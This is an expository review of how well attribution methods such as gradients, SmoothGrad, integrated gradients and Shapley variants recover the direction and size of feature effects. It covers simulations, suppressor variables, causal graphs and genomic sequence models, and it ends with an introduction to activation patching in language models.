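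Gradient times input had a sign agreement of 0.205 entirely because it ranked the wrong features highest. On all eight datasets, every feature it shared with the true list had the right sign. Agarwal and colleagues had rescaled each feature to run from 0 to 1, and multiplying a slope by a positive number cannot change its sign. If they had subtracted the mean from each feature instead, gradient times input would have had the opposite sign to the coefficient wherever a feature's value was negative.

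OpenXAI also includes neural networks, but the published results for them do not cover whether each method gets the sign right. Agarwal and colleagues added a little noise to the features that each method ranked highest and measured the absolute change in the predicted probability. With so little noise, the change depends mostly on local slopes, so this test again favours methods that estimate slopes. For a network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, the average change was 0.230 for the gradient, 0.233 for the path-averaged slope and 0.071 for gradient times input. Ranking the features by random numbers gave 0.069, almost the same as gradient times input.

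Krishna and colleagues compared the methods with one another, rather than with known effects, on data about criminal defendants and loan applicants. The gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with IG, but the two pairs disagreed strongly. One would expect this if the first pair measures slopes and the second measures contributions.

### Contributions in additive data

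In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright chose contributions as the truth. They object to using gradients to judge methods that aim to divide up an output. They generated data from the formula

Y = β₀ + β₁g(X₁) + … + β_p g(X_p) + ε

where ε is noise with a variance of 1. The function g was linear, piecewise linear or discontinuous, and each continuous feature followed a normal distribution with a mean between −2 and 2. For categorical features, the levels had equally spaced effects from −1 to 1. After training a ReLU network with three hidden layers, they took each feature in turn and correlated its attributions with its true contributions βⱼg(xⱼ) over 1,000 test inputs.

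In their main experiment, Koenen and Wright trained 200 networks in each setting on data with 12 features. Four features had a weak coefficient of 0.1, four a medium one of 0.4 and four a strong one of 1. The gradient's correlation with the true contributions varied widely around zero for continuous features, whatever the strength of the effect, and was strongly negative for binary features. Gradient times input did well when effects were linear, but correlated only moderately when they were not. IG correlated strongly with the true contributions in every setting, as did the Shapley-based methods, which average IG or DeepLIFT over many baselines drawn from the data. The Shapley-based methods tended to do better than IG on weak and medium effects.

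Koenen and Wright rightly conclude that plain gradients are unsuitable for dividing a prediction into contributions, but a gradient can be close to the true coefficient even when its correlation with the contributions is near zero. When an effect is linear, the true slope is the same at every input, so a perfect gradient would be constant and its correlation with the contributions would be undefined. A trained network's gradient varies a little around the coefficient, so the correlation depends only on whether those small errors rise or fall with the feature. If the coefficient is 1 and the gradient stays between 0.98 and 1.02, its sign is always right and its size is never off by more than 2%, yet its correlation with the contributions could be anything from −1 to 1.

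The negative correlations for binary features don't necessarily involve wrong signs either. Suppose the output should rise by 1 when a feature switches from 0 to 1, and the network learns

f(x) = 1.5x − 0.5x²

This gives the right output at both values. The slope is 1.5 at x = 0 and 0.5 at x = 1. It is positive at both but smaller where the contribution is larger, so the correlation is −1. Koenen and Wright suspect that the networks behaved unusually around 0 and 1. The data contain no values between 0 and 1, so they do not determine the slope at either end and would not have prevented this.

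Gradient times input also had negative correlations for binary features with weak effects, and these do indicate a sign error. Its attribution is 0 when x = 0 and equals the slope when x = 1, so it can correlate negatively with the contributions only if the average slope at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the coefficient. For example, the earlier function 3x − 2x² goes from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, and IG gives +1, but the slope at x = 1 is −1.

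Categorical features with more levels caused a different problem for the gradient. Koenen and Wright one-hot encoded these features, giving each level its own column that is 1 for inputs at that level and 0 for the rest. They then added up the attributions of each feature's columns. This makes sense for contributions, but the sum of the gradients is the rate at which the output would change if all the columns increased together, which cannot happen in the data. In a linear model with four levels whose effects are −1, −⅓, ⅓ and 1, the slopes add up to zero for every input.

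### What the correlations say about signs

Adding a constant to every attribution doesn't change the correlation with the true contributions, so a method can have a correlation of 1 and still give many contributions the wrong sign. In one of Koenen and Wright's smaller examples, a feature has a coefficient of 1, a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. If the network learns this effect exactly, IG gives the feature a positive attribution for 98% of inputs with a zero baseline, but for only half with the mean as baseline. Both versions have a correlation of 1 with the true contributions, but their signs differ for 48% of inputs.

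A high correlation does say something about relative direction. If attributions and contributions are jointly normal with correlation r, and both are measured from their own averages, their signs agree with probability

½ + arcsin(r)/π

Of two inputs chosen at random, the one with the larger contribution gets the larger attribution 67% of the time when the correlation is 0.5 and 86% of the time when it is 0.9. An analyst could therefore use a method whose attributions correlate strongly with contributions to judge whether income helped one applicant more than another, but the correlation doesn't show whether income helped either of them compared with a particular baseline.

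Even the weak effects in this experiment were also large enough for the data to show their sign. Koenen and Wright generated 2,000 examples per network and set a third aside to monitor training. With the remaining 1,333 or so, an ordinary linear regression would estimate each linear coefficient with a standard error of about 0.027, so it would get the sign of a coefficient of 0.1 wrong less than once in 5,000 times. Neural networks are more flexible and may do worse.

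### Scaling and the baseline

Koenen and Wright separately tested three ways of preparing the data, using 12 equally strong features and 200 repetitions. They left continuous features as they were, divided them by their largest absolute value, or standardised them by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. For linear effects, the choice made little difference to IG or gradient times input. For more complex effects, the methods that measure from zero became less accurate and less stable unless the features were standardised. Using the mean as IG's baseline largely solved the problem. Standardisation makes the mean zero, so the zero and mean baselines are then the same.

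The baseline's effect is surprising. In an additive function, IG gives feature j the amount hⱼ(xⱼ) − hⱼ(x′ⱼ), where hⱼ is the part of the function that depends on feature j. Changing the baseline changes only the second term, which is the same for every input and so cannot affect a correlation. The drop therefore suggests that the networks were not quite additive, probably because they had learned some interactions that were absent from the formula. Approximating the integral with 50 points may also have introduced some error.

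Encoding categories as integers also made the zero-baseline methods less accurate, because it imposes an order on the categories and puts zero at an arbitrary place in that order. Using the mean as the baseline helped here too. With standardised continuous features and one-hot categories, most of the methods agreed with each other. The exceptions were the methods based on plain gradients and one other method that weights positive and negative contributions differently.

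Koenen and Wright infer that attribution methods disagree mainly because of their baselines. Their data had no interactions, which favoured this conclusion because IG, baseline Shapley and the removal effect then all have the same target. The features were also independent. In simulations with a known causal graph, where some features influence others, *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) found that ordinary IG scored far below a version that follows the graph.

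### Relevant and irrelevant features

The gradient did much better when Koenen and Wright tested how well it identified relevant features. They generated data with 20 features, only ten of which affected the outcome. For each test input, they counted how many of the ten features with the largest absolute attributions were relevant. They repeated this 500 times with different amounts of training data.

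The plain gradient separated the relevant features from the irrelevant ones almost perfectly when effects were linear or categorical, even with little training data. On nonlinear effects, it also did very well when data were scarce, but the Shapley-based methods overtook it with more data. IG with a mean baseline was clearly worse than the Shapley-based methods, although the two had performed almost identically at estimating contributions. Gradient times input generally did worse still.

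An example shows why a single baseline causes trouble here. Suppose a network has learned a slope of 1 for each relevant feature and, by mistake, 0.1 for each irrelevant one, and all the features are standardised. The gradient puts every relevant feature first. IG with the mean as baseline multiplies each slope by the feature's value, so a relevant feature close to its mean gets almost nothing. A relevant feature has a smaller absolute attribution than an irrelevant one with probability

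(2/π) × arctan(0.1) ≈ 0.06

With ten features of each kind there are 100 such pairs, so IG puts about six of them in the wrong order for a typical input. Its contributions are still correct, since a feature at its mean contributes nothing relative to the mean. The order counts as wrong because the test is based on whether a feature matters in general, regardless of its present value.

In a linear model, the Shapley-based methods estimate the same quantity as IG with the mean as baseline, so this example does not explain their advantage. Koenen and Wright suggest that averaging over many baselines may give smaller attributions to irrelevant features. The test uses only absolute values, so it does not measure whether a method gets the direction of an effect right.

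### Interactions

Feng and colleagues compared IG with baseline Shapley in ReLU networks trained on 10,000 simulated examples. The features were spread evenly between −1 and 2, and the baseline was the midpoint, 0.5. The first formula was a sum of five single-feature functions, including a cube and an exponential. The two methods agree exactly on such a formula, so any difference had to come from the network's imperfect fit. The differences were small over 100 inputs.

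The second formula had eight features and several kinds of interaction:

f(x) = x₁ + … + x₈ + x₁x₂ + 0.5x₃x₄² + 2 max(x₅, x₆) + 1.5|x₇ + x₈|

Here the methods can differ even if the network reproduces the formula exactly, because they divide a term like 2 max(x₅, x₆) differently between its features, as with min(x₁, x₂) in the earlier example. In the trained networks, Feng and colleagues found differences between the methods that were not much larger than those in the formula itself.

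These results are reassuring about size but offer little evidence about sign. Each feature has its own term with a coefficient of 1, and no interaction is strong enough to outweigh that term on average. The formula therefore makes both the path-averaged slope and baseline Shapley divided by the displacement positive for every feature at every input in the simulated range, so the methods cannot give opposite signs. In the earlier example, x₁(1 − 2.5x₂²), IG was positive and baseline Shapley negative because the interaction is strong enough to reverse the effect. Feng and colleagues also compared the methods only with each other, so their simulations cannot show which one was closer to any particular effect.

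### Networks built by hand

In all of these simulations, an attribution may differ from the formula because the network did not learn the formula. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the correct label depended on objects at both the centre and the edge of an image. A network reached 100% accuracy on its training data using only the objects at the edge. An attribution method that correctly ignored the centre would have received a lower score for doing so.

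To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues set a network's weights by hand so that it identifies the most common foreground colour in an image of coloured patches on a plain background. The network detects each colour, counts its pixels and uses the counts as logits, which softmax converts into probabilities. A pixel of the chosen colour therefore raises that colour's probability, and a pixel of any other foreground colour lowers it, so the true sign of every foreground pixel's effect is known. Background pixels have no effect.

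The researchers scored each method with F1, with a pass mark of 0.5. F1 combines precision (how much of the attribution falls on relevant pixels) and recall (how much of the relevant area it covers). DeepSHAP, a Shapley-based method that builds on DeepLIFT, passed when they ignored signs. It failed on both positive and negative pixels when they compared each group with attributions of the same sign. DeepSHAP found the right features but often got their directions wrong, giving opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of the same colour even though these have identical effects.

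IG passed when its baseline was the true background colour, whose red, green and blue values are all 20 on a scale from 0 to 255. It failed with a black baseline, where all three are 0. The improvement came mainly from precision, and part of it was inevitable, because with the true background as baseline every background pixel has a displacement of zero and so must get an attribution of zero. With a black baseline, each background pixel has a small displacement and can get a nonzero attribution. In a real photograph, nobody knows which baseline would give every background pixel a displacement of zero.

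The hand-built network's response also changes unusually abruptly. To recognise a red value of N, the network uses ReLUs to build a function that equals 0 at N − 1, rises to 1 at N and returns to 0 at N + 1. A matching pixel sits on the peak, where the slope is undefined, and the function is flat along nearly all of the path from the baseline. A sum of 50 evenly spaced gradients could easily miss the rise or greatly overstate it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network does not fully resemble a trained one. They use their test to expose unreliable methods and do not treat passing it as proof that a method will work elsewhere.

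Because they knew the true effects, they could also check the popular tests that insert or delete pixels. They ranked the attribution methods by how well each identified the pixels with positive effects, and compared this ranking with the one from each test. The rank correlation for the insertion test was 0.42, but it fell to 0.02 when the network behaved unpredictably on colours it was not built for, as trained networks often do on unfamiliar inputs.

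### Simulations that score signs

Anakok, Barbillon and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability of Graph Neural Networks to Assess Effects of Global Change Drivers*, directly scored the signs of estimated feature effects in trained networks. They studied how climate and land use affect the links between plants and their insect pollinators, using a graph neural network, which takes in nodes, their features and the links between them. The network's output was the average predicted probability of a link.

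In their simplest simulation, three features of each node made links more likely, three made them less likely and fifty were noise. The researchers simulated 30 such graphs with 1,000 nodes of the kind being explained, trained a network on each and averaged each feature's signed attributions over the nodes. Other simulations imitated how volunteers collect data in a French pollinator survey, or let a feature's effect vary between groups of nodes. The table gives the share of positive effects, then of negative effects, whose attributions had the right sign.

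| Simulation | SmoothGrad | Gradient times input | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| One effect per feature, 50 noise features | 100%, 100% | 100%, 1% | 100%, 0% |
| Effects that reverse between two groups | 47%, 84% | 47%, 54% | 53%, 43% |
| One effect per feature, survey-like data | 73%, 67% | 73%, 33% | 70%, 36% |
| Effects that vary among 83 plant groups, survey-like data | 70%, 70% | 61%, 37% | 62%, 37% |

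In the simplest simulation, IG gave a positive average to every feature with a real effect, including all 90 with negative effects. Across the ten simulations in the paper, the mean of its two percentages was between 41% and 53%, so it did no better than guessing. SmoothGrad's mean was between 66% and 100%.

The averaging can explain this failure even if every individual attribution is right. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so for gradient times input

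average(x × slope) = average(x) × average(slope) + covariance(x, slope)

The features in these simulations had a mean of zero, so the first term on the right is close to zero. The remaining term depends on whether the slope increases or decreases with the feature, not on whether the slope is positive or negative. For example, f(x) = e^(−x) decreases everywhere, and its average slope is −1.65 when x is drawn from a standard normal distribution. But gradient times input averages +1.65, and IG with a baseline of 0 averages +0.65. The increasing function e^x gives the same two averages. Similar curvature in the trained networks would produce the pattern that Anakok and colleagues found.

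In this example, IG's sign is correct for every individual input. The simulation is therefore strong evidence against averaging signed contributions to find a feature's general direction, but weak evidence about IG's sign for a single prediction. Dividing each attribution by the feature's displacement from the baseline before averaging would give the right direction for both e^x and e^(−x).

IG was better than SmoothGrad at separating real effects from noise by size in these two simulations. Anakok and colleagues measured how often a feature with a real effect had a larger absolute score than a noise feature, where guessing would give 50%. In the simplest simulation, the rate was 100% for IG and 88% for SmoothGrad. On survey-like data with one effect per feature, it was about 80% for IG and only 16% for SmoothGrad, even though SmoothGrad was better at signs. They therefore used IG to rank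 the features in the real survey and SmoothGrad to decide the direction of their effects.

Neither method worked well when effects differed between groups. When there were two groups, the researchers did not give the network each node's group as an input, so it may never have learned that the effect reversed. In that case, the attributions might describe the network accurately even though the network itself would be wrong. With 83 groups, the network did receive each node's group, but SmoothGrad still gave the right sign only 70% of the time, and none of the methods was much better than chance at separating real effects from noise.

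### Conditions for direction and size

The table lists the conditions under which each method recovered the sign and size of a feature's effect. "Not scored" means the simulation did not compare the method's signs with the true ones.

| Method | Conditions | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Logistic regression, coefficients as truth (Agarwal and colleagues) | Right, as the algebra guarantees | Same order as the coefficients |
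| Gradient | Additive data, trained networks (Koenen and Wright) | Not scored | Good at separating relevant from irrelevant features; does not estimate contributions |
| SmoothGrad | Graph network, one effect per feature (Anakok and colleagues) | All right in the simplest case, about 70% on survey-like data | Good in the simplest case, poor on survey-like data |
| SmoothGrad | Graph network, effects that differ between groups (Anakok and colleagues) | 66–71% right | Close to chance or worse |
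| Gradient times input | Additive data (Koenen and Wright) | Wrong on average for weak binary features; otherwise not scored | Good for linear effects, moderate for nonlinear ones |
| IG, mean baseline | Additive data (Koenen and Wright) | Not scored | Follows contributions closely; weaker at finding relevant features |
| IG, signed average over nodes | Graph network (Anakok and colleagues) | No better than guessing | Good when each feature has one effect |
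| IG, one prediction | Hand-built image network (Zhang and colleagues) | Passed the overall test only with the true background as baseline | Same result, since one score covers both |
| Shapley-based methods | Additive data (Koenen and Wright) | Not scored | Follow contributions closely, including weak ones; good at finding relevant features |
| DeepSHAP | Hand-built image network (Zhang and colleagues) | Failed for both positive and negative effects | Found the relevant pixels |

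## Does the sign in the network match the sign in the data?

People often use attributions to learn about the world rather than the network. An auditor may only want to know how income affects the output of a bank's network, but a biologist who trains a network on genomes wants to know whether a gene variant raises the risk of a disease. In most of the simulations so far, the features were independent, so the same sign could often serve both purposes. Real features are usually correlated, so an attribution can describe an accurate network perfectly and still have the opposite sign to the relationship the biologist cares about.

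### A feature that cancels noise

Suppose a network estimates how loudly someone is speaking, s, in a room with a noisy fan, d, with both measured as deviations from their averages. One microphone stands near the speaker and records x₁ = s + d. The other stands near the fan and records mostly the fan, with a little speech: x₂ = d + 0.3s. Subtracting one recording from the other removes the fan:

x₁ − x₂ = 0.7s, so s = (x₁ − x₂)/0.7

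A network that learns this formula makes perfect predictions. Its coefficient for x₂ is −1/0.7, or about −1.43. Yet x₂ tends to be higher when the speech is louder. If s and d are independent and have the same variance, the correlation between x₂ and s is +0.29.

Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable, because a model can use it to remove noise from another feature. Some definitions require a suppressor to have no association with the target. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simple example where the second microphone records only the fan, x₂ = d. The coefficients are then 1 and −1, so the two features look equally important, although x₂ alone contains no information about the speech.

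The table gives four answers about x₂ in the original example, assuming s and d each have a variance of 1.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How does the network's output change if x₂ rises and x₁ stays the same? | It falls by 1.43 per unit |
| How does speech differ between moments with high and low x₂? | It is louder by 0.28 per unit, on average |
| How does it differ if x₁ is the same at both moments? | It is quieter by 1.43 per unit |
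| How does speech change if someone turns up the second microphone? | It does not change |

The gradient and the path-averaged slope from integrated gradients (IG) both give the first answer. At s = 1 and d = 0, with a zero baseline, IG attributes +1.43 to x₁ and −0.43 to x₂, which add up to the output of 1. Both attributions are correct, and the negative sign matches a fact about the data. When x₁ is the same at two moments, a higher x₂ means that more of the sound came from the fan. But it would be wrong to conclude from the negative sign that the second microphone records less when the person speaks louder.

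### Is it an error to score a suppressor?

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what attribution methods do when a suppressor is independent of the label. In their example, the label y is 1 or −1, x₁ is the label plus noise, and x₂ is only noise. The two noises have correlation c and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. The weights of the best possible classifier satisfy

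w₂/w₁ = −c × σ₁/σ₂

With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, this ratio is −1.01, so x₂, which contains only noise, gets a slightly larger weight in magnitude than the feature that contains the label. The gradient therefore gives x₂ a nonzero score, and so does IG unless x₂ is at its baseline. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) classes gradient-based methods, IG, SHAP and LIME as "suppressor attributors".

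Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes a feature's influence on the model from its statistical relation to the target, and argues that only features statistically related to the target should count as important. Wilming and colleagues adopt this standard. In their example, the activation pattern, which is the covariance between each feature and the model's output, meets the standard by giving the suppressor zero. In the microphone example it gives +1 for x₁ and +0.3 for x₂, matching the signs in the data. But an engineer who used these numbers to predict how the network responds to turning up the second microphone would get the direction wrong.

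*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) argues that no single definition of importance is correct, and compares definitions by what they count as an irrelevant feature. A feature can be irrelevant because it is independent of the outcome, because it adds no information once the other features are known, because the network's output does not depend on it, or because changing it would not change the outcome. IG concerns the network's output, so under the third definition a nonzero attribution for a suppressor is correct.

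Raskutti and colleagues prove that some of these definitions agree under certain conditions. For example, the function ignores a feature if and only if that feature adds no information, provided that the function determines the outcome exactly, the other features do not determine this one, and some technical conditions hold. But these results only cover whether a feature is irrelevant, so the signs can still differ. In the microphone example, which meets the conditions, x₂ has a negative slope and a positive correlation.

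Requiring every important feature to be associated with the target would also exclude features that matter only in combination. Suppose the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. The two coins together determine the outcome, but knowing only one doesn't help predict it. It therefore seems better to accept attributions for suppressors as facts about the network and to use a different method for questions about the data.

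Someone debugging a network still needs to know why it uses a feature. A suppressor often makes predictions more accurate, but a confounded feature, such as a watermark that appears mostly on photographs of dogs, can make a network fail when the association disappears. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether attributions reveal this kind of reliance. They trained networks to distinguish 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs. In one dataset, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark. In another, half of each did, and in a third, none did.

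The network trained on the first dataset used the watermark. Its chance of scoring a random dog above a random cat fell from 92% to 79% on images where the watermark was equally common in both classes. Yet IG and four other methods highlighted the watermark in all the networks, including those trained without it. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in that area's importance, while the watermark's relationship to the class during training explained at most 3%. However, Clark and colleagues used absolute values. The watermark should consistently push the first network's output toward "dog", so the signs might have revealed a difference that the absolute values hid.

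Another approach is to remove the correlations between features before training. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) tests this with whitening, a linear transformation that produces uncorrelated features with equal variance. In a linear regression on whitened features, each coefficient is proportional to the feature's covariance with the target, so the sign in the model matches the sign in the data.

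But a whitened feature is a mixture of the original ones. In the microphone example, the whitening that stays closest to the original features replaces x₂ with roughly 1.82x₂ − 0.88x₁. This mixture's covariance with the speech and its coefficient in the model are both −0.33. The signs now match, but they are the signs for the mixture, and x₂ itself is still positively correlated with the speech.

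### When the data alone give the wrong sign

The same reversal can occur without a neural network. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. They simulate the glucose reading as

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, and 15% of patients have diabetes. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of diabetes are approximately

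0.4 × (G − 0.4C − 109)

The coefficient for C is −0.16. At a glucose reading of 125, a patient with C = 20 has a 96% chance of diabetes, while one with C = 60 has a 4% chance. The coefficient is negative because a large breakfast explains the high reading and so leaves less reason to suspect diabetes, not because it protects against the disease.

Glucose is a collider, a variable with two or more causes. Among patients with the same value of a collider, its causes can become associated even if they are independent in the population. Martin and Haufe show that ordinary Shapley values, defined from expected outcomes in the data, therefore give breakfast a negative relevance. In a second simulation, high body mass index was associated with a higher risk of diabetes, but its Shapley values indicated a lower risk because the model also used two measures of blood sugar. In real measurements of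 eight proteins, the protein PKC had a slightly positive association with the target protein but mixed or negative Shapley values.

Martin and Haufe's alternative, cc-Shapley, calculates each feature's contribution as if the other features had been set by intervention. If a doctor could set a patient's glucose to 125, the reading would no longer depend on breakfast or diabetes, so knowing about the breakfast would not change the estimated risk, and breakfast would get a contribution of zero. The calculation requires a causal graph, a map of which variables affect which others, because colliders generally can't be identified from data alone.

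### Following a causal graph

*Causal Integrated Gradients* adds a causal graph to IG. It fits a separate model that predicts each feature from its direct causes in the graph. It then credits each feature with its direct effect on the network's output plus its effect through the features it influences. Those features keep credit only for the part that their causes do not explain.

For example, suppose the network computes f = x₂, and x₂ equals 2x₁ plus a residual. With input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), IG attributes 0 to x₁ and 3 to x₂. The causal version gives x₁ an indirect attribution of

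∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂x₁ × dx₁/dα dα = 1 × 2 × 1 = 2

and leaves x₂ with 1, the change in its residual. The total is still 3. If the input were (1, 1), IG would give x₂ +1, but the causal version would give +2 to x₁ and −1 to x₂, because x₂ is lower than x₁ would lead one to expect.

The method violates the dummy axiom because it gives x₁ a nonzero attribution even though the network doesn't use x₁. The paper describes the method as true to the data rather than to the model and does not recommend it for debugging a network.

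In the breakfast example, the causal version gives the correct answer. Each unit of carbohydrate directly lowers the log-odds by 0.16, but it also raises glucose by 0.4, and glucose raises the log-odds by 0.4 per unit. The total effect is −0.16 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0. The causal version would not change the sign in the microphone example, because neither recording causes the other. Their correlation comes from the fan and the speech, which are not among the features. The paper states that an unmeasured common cause can distort the direct effects.

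One synthetic test used a linear model trained on data with a known causal graph. It compared each feature's attribution with how much the model's output changed when that feature was set to its input value instead of its baseline. For features with no causes of their own, the causal version ranked the effects almost perfectly, slightly better than a causal form of SHAP and much better than IG. It took minutes, while the Shapley-based methods took hours. However, the test used the true relationships between features, so it did not include errors from learning them.

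The researchers then simulated gene activity in single cells and trained a network to predict how far each cell had developed. They compared how well the methods found the transcription factors (proteins that switch other genes on or off) that drove the simulation. The causal version found them best, and beat IG at every stage of development. For real blood cells, a network predicted whether a cell had been exposed to interferon-β, an immune signal. No exact graph exists for these cells, so the researchers used one from a database of known gene interactions. The causal version's score for ranking responsive transcription factors above other genes was two to three times that of IG and DeepSHAP. IG and DeepSHAP were better at finding the genes whose activity changed, many of which lie downstream of those factors.

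The method tolerated extra arrows in the graph but did worse when the researchers removed or reversed true ones. All three experiments measured how well it ranked or found features, so a good result does not show whether a particular transcription factor raised or lowered the output.

### Finding genetic variants

Genomics researchers can check attributions against measurements, such as whether people with one version of a DNA variant are taller or have a more active gene than people with another. But most tests of attribution in genomics only check whether a method finds the right variants.

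In *Interpreting artificial neural networks to detect genome-wide association signals for complex traits*, Yelmen, Alver and colleagues (2026) simulated a disease using the real genomes of 9,139 people. They chose 100 or 1,000 causal variants out of 290,522 and gave each effect a random size and sign. They trained ten networks in each of six settings and looked for variants with consistently large attributions. With a strict threshold, integrated gradients (IG) produced fewer false positives than the plain gradient. IG also had higher precision than standard regression in most settings, but it usually found fewer of the causal variants.

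Reynolds and Pan (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about the gradient and IG in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*. They trained networks to predict height from more than half a million variants in about 300,000 people, and added 400 artificial variants with known effects. An additive variant has an effect for each copy a person carries, a dominant one has its full effect with one copy, and a recessive one has an effect only with two copies. The effect of an epistatic variant depends on another variant. Recall is the share of the artificial variants that a method placed in its top 1%. To estimate precision, Reynolds and Pan trained another network with shuffled decoy variants and counted how many decoys reached the top 1%.

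| Method | Additive recall | Dominant recall | Recessive recall | Epistatic recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| IG | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| IG averaged over noisy inputs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.85 |

The baselines may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Reynolds and Pan used the most common genotype as the baseline, so IG gave a variant a score of zero in everyone who had that genotype. Suppose 10% of the copies of a variant are the rarer version. Then 81% of people carry no copies of the rarer version, and the average distance from the baseline is 0.2 copies. If 40% are the rarer version, the most common genotype has one copy of it and the average distance is 0.52. In a linear network, the first variant would need a slope 2.6 times as large as the second to get the same average score.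 Adding noise moves people away from the baseline, which may be why it helped IG so much.

Yelmen and colleagues coded the three genotypes as −1, 0 and 1 and used 0 as the baseline, so only people with one copy of each version had zero displacement. For the rarer variant in this example, 18% of people would have zero displacement instead of 81%.

Neither study tests signs, because both averaged the absolute values of the attributions.

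Rijal, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring genotype-phenotype maps using attention models*, compared the signed effects in fitted models with the true effects. They used the genomes of about 100,000 yeast from a cross between two strains, and simulated a trait for each with a formula that included interactions among four positions. They switched each position between its two versions in the models' input and measured the change in the prediction. This requires no attribution method, so any errors come from the models.

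The average effects correlated with the true ones at 0.82 for an attention network, 0.83 for a linear model and 0.87 for a model that also included pairs of positions. If the effects were normally distributed around zero, a correlation of 0.82 would mean about 81% of the signs were right. The model with pairs consistently underestimated large effects, while the attention network did not.

One likely cause of the underestimation is regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients that helps prevent overfitting. For a single feature with a variance of 1 and a true coefficient β, adding a penalty of λ times the squared coefficient to the average squared error gives an estimate of

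β/(1 + λ)

With λ = 0.25, the model learns 80% of the true effect. The sign stays the same, but other errors can more easily reverse a smaller effect. An exact attribution would reproduce the underestimate.

### Predicting the direction in a person's genome

Sequence models take a stretch of DNA and predict how active a gene will be. Researchers can use them to predict whether a variant will raise or lower a gene's activity, even if nobody has studied that variant. In 2023, two studies tested such predictions on people whose DNA and gene activity had both been measured.

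*Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression* (Sasse et al., 2023) used data from 839 people and found that current models often could not predict the direction of a variant's effect. It traced the problem to the models' poor representation of how short DNA patterns, called motifs, work in combination.

Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models*, correlated predicted and measured activity across people, one gene at a time. A negative correlation means the model tended to predict higher activity for people who had lower activity. Genes with strongly associated variants nearby had larger correlations in absolute value, but these were no more likely to be positive than negative. The models responded to DNA differences that mattered, but predicted the direction of their effects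 no better than chance. Some genes had strongly negative correlations even when the variant was close to where the gene starts, so the difficulty of modelling distant DNA cannot be the only explanation.

These errors come from the networks, because both studies compared the networks' predictions directly with measurements. Even a perfect attribution method would report the same wrong directions. An attribution method can also add its own errors. A variant replaces one DNA letter with another, and a gradient only estimates the effect of this replacement from the slope at one of the two letters. Running the network on both versions of the sequence gives the effect it actually predicts. The attribution method has made an error if its sign differs from that of the predicted effect, and the network has made one if the predicted effect and the variant's true effect have different signs.

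An error in the network and an error in the attribution can cancel. Suppose a variant lowers a gene's activity, but the network predicts an increase and the attribution is negative. The attribution then matches the biology but misdescribes the network, so agreement with known biology is weak evidence that an attribution method works. The measured association can also mislead, because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together and the effect may come from a neighbour.

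Training data may explain why sequence models get the direction of effects wrong. Drusinsky, Whalen and Pollard (2026), in *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes*, point out that these models usually learn from a reference genome, which contains one version of each gene's sequence. The data therefore show how activity differs between genes, but not how it differs between variants of the same gene. Suppose a motif that reduces activity occurs mostly near very active genes. Across genes, the motif would be associated with higher activity, so a network could learn a positive effect even though adding the motif to any one gene would lower that gene's activity.

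Drusinsky and colleagues therefore built Variformer by further training a sequence model on people's own genomes and gene activity. *Training deep learning models on personalized genomic sequences improves variant effect prediction* (He, Palamuttam and Danko, 2025) found that training on matched personal genomes improved predictions of variants' effects. A simpler alternative is a linear model that predicts a gene's activity from how many copies of each nearby variant a person has. *Fine-tuning sequence-to-expression models on personal genome and transcriptome data* (2026) notes that linear models of this kind ignore the surrounding DNA, whereas sequence models can in principle handle rare and new variants.

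AlphaGenome, a sequence model from Google DeepMind, has improved on earlier models without training on individual genomes. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (2026) gives an example in which replacing an A with a C is associated with lower activity of the gene APOL4. The measured effect was −0.709 and the model's score was −1.52, so AlphaGenome got the direction right, although the two numbers are on different scales.

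*AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations* (2025) tested AlphaGenome on 300 genes with data from 953 people. Its predictions correlated significantly better with people's measured gene activity than those of Enformer, an older model. But the study concluded that AlphaGenome, which was trained on activity averaged over the population, still has important limitations in predicting differences between individuals.

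## Do attributions inside a model predict what an intervention does?

Researchers also apply plain gradients and integrated gradients to the parts inside a language model. Anyone with a copy of the model can check the resulting attributions by changing a part and running the model again. A part may be a neuron, a connection or an attention head, which moves information between tokens (words or pieces of words). It may also be a feature of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions out of many thousands. The hope is that people can interpret each direction individually.

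### Attribution patching

The usual intervention is activation patching, which needs two texts that differ in one controlled way. In a standard test, the input is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the correct next word is "Mary". Changing the second "John" to a third name removes the clue that the answer is "Mary" rather than "John". The researcher runs the model on the original text but replaces one part's activation with its value from the changed text. The effect is the resulting change in some output, such as the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

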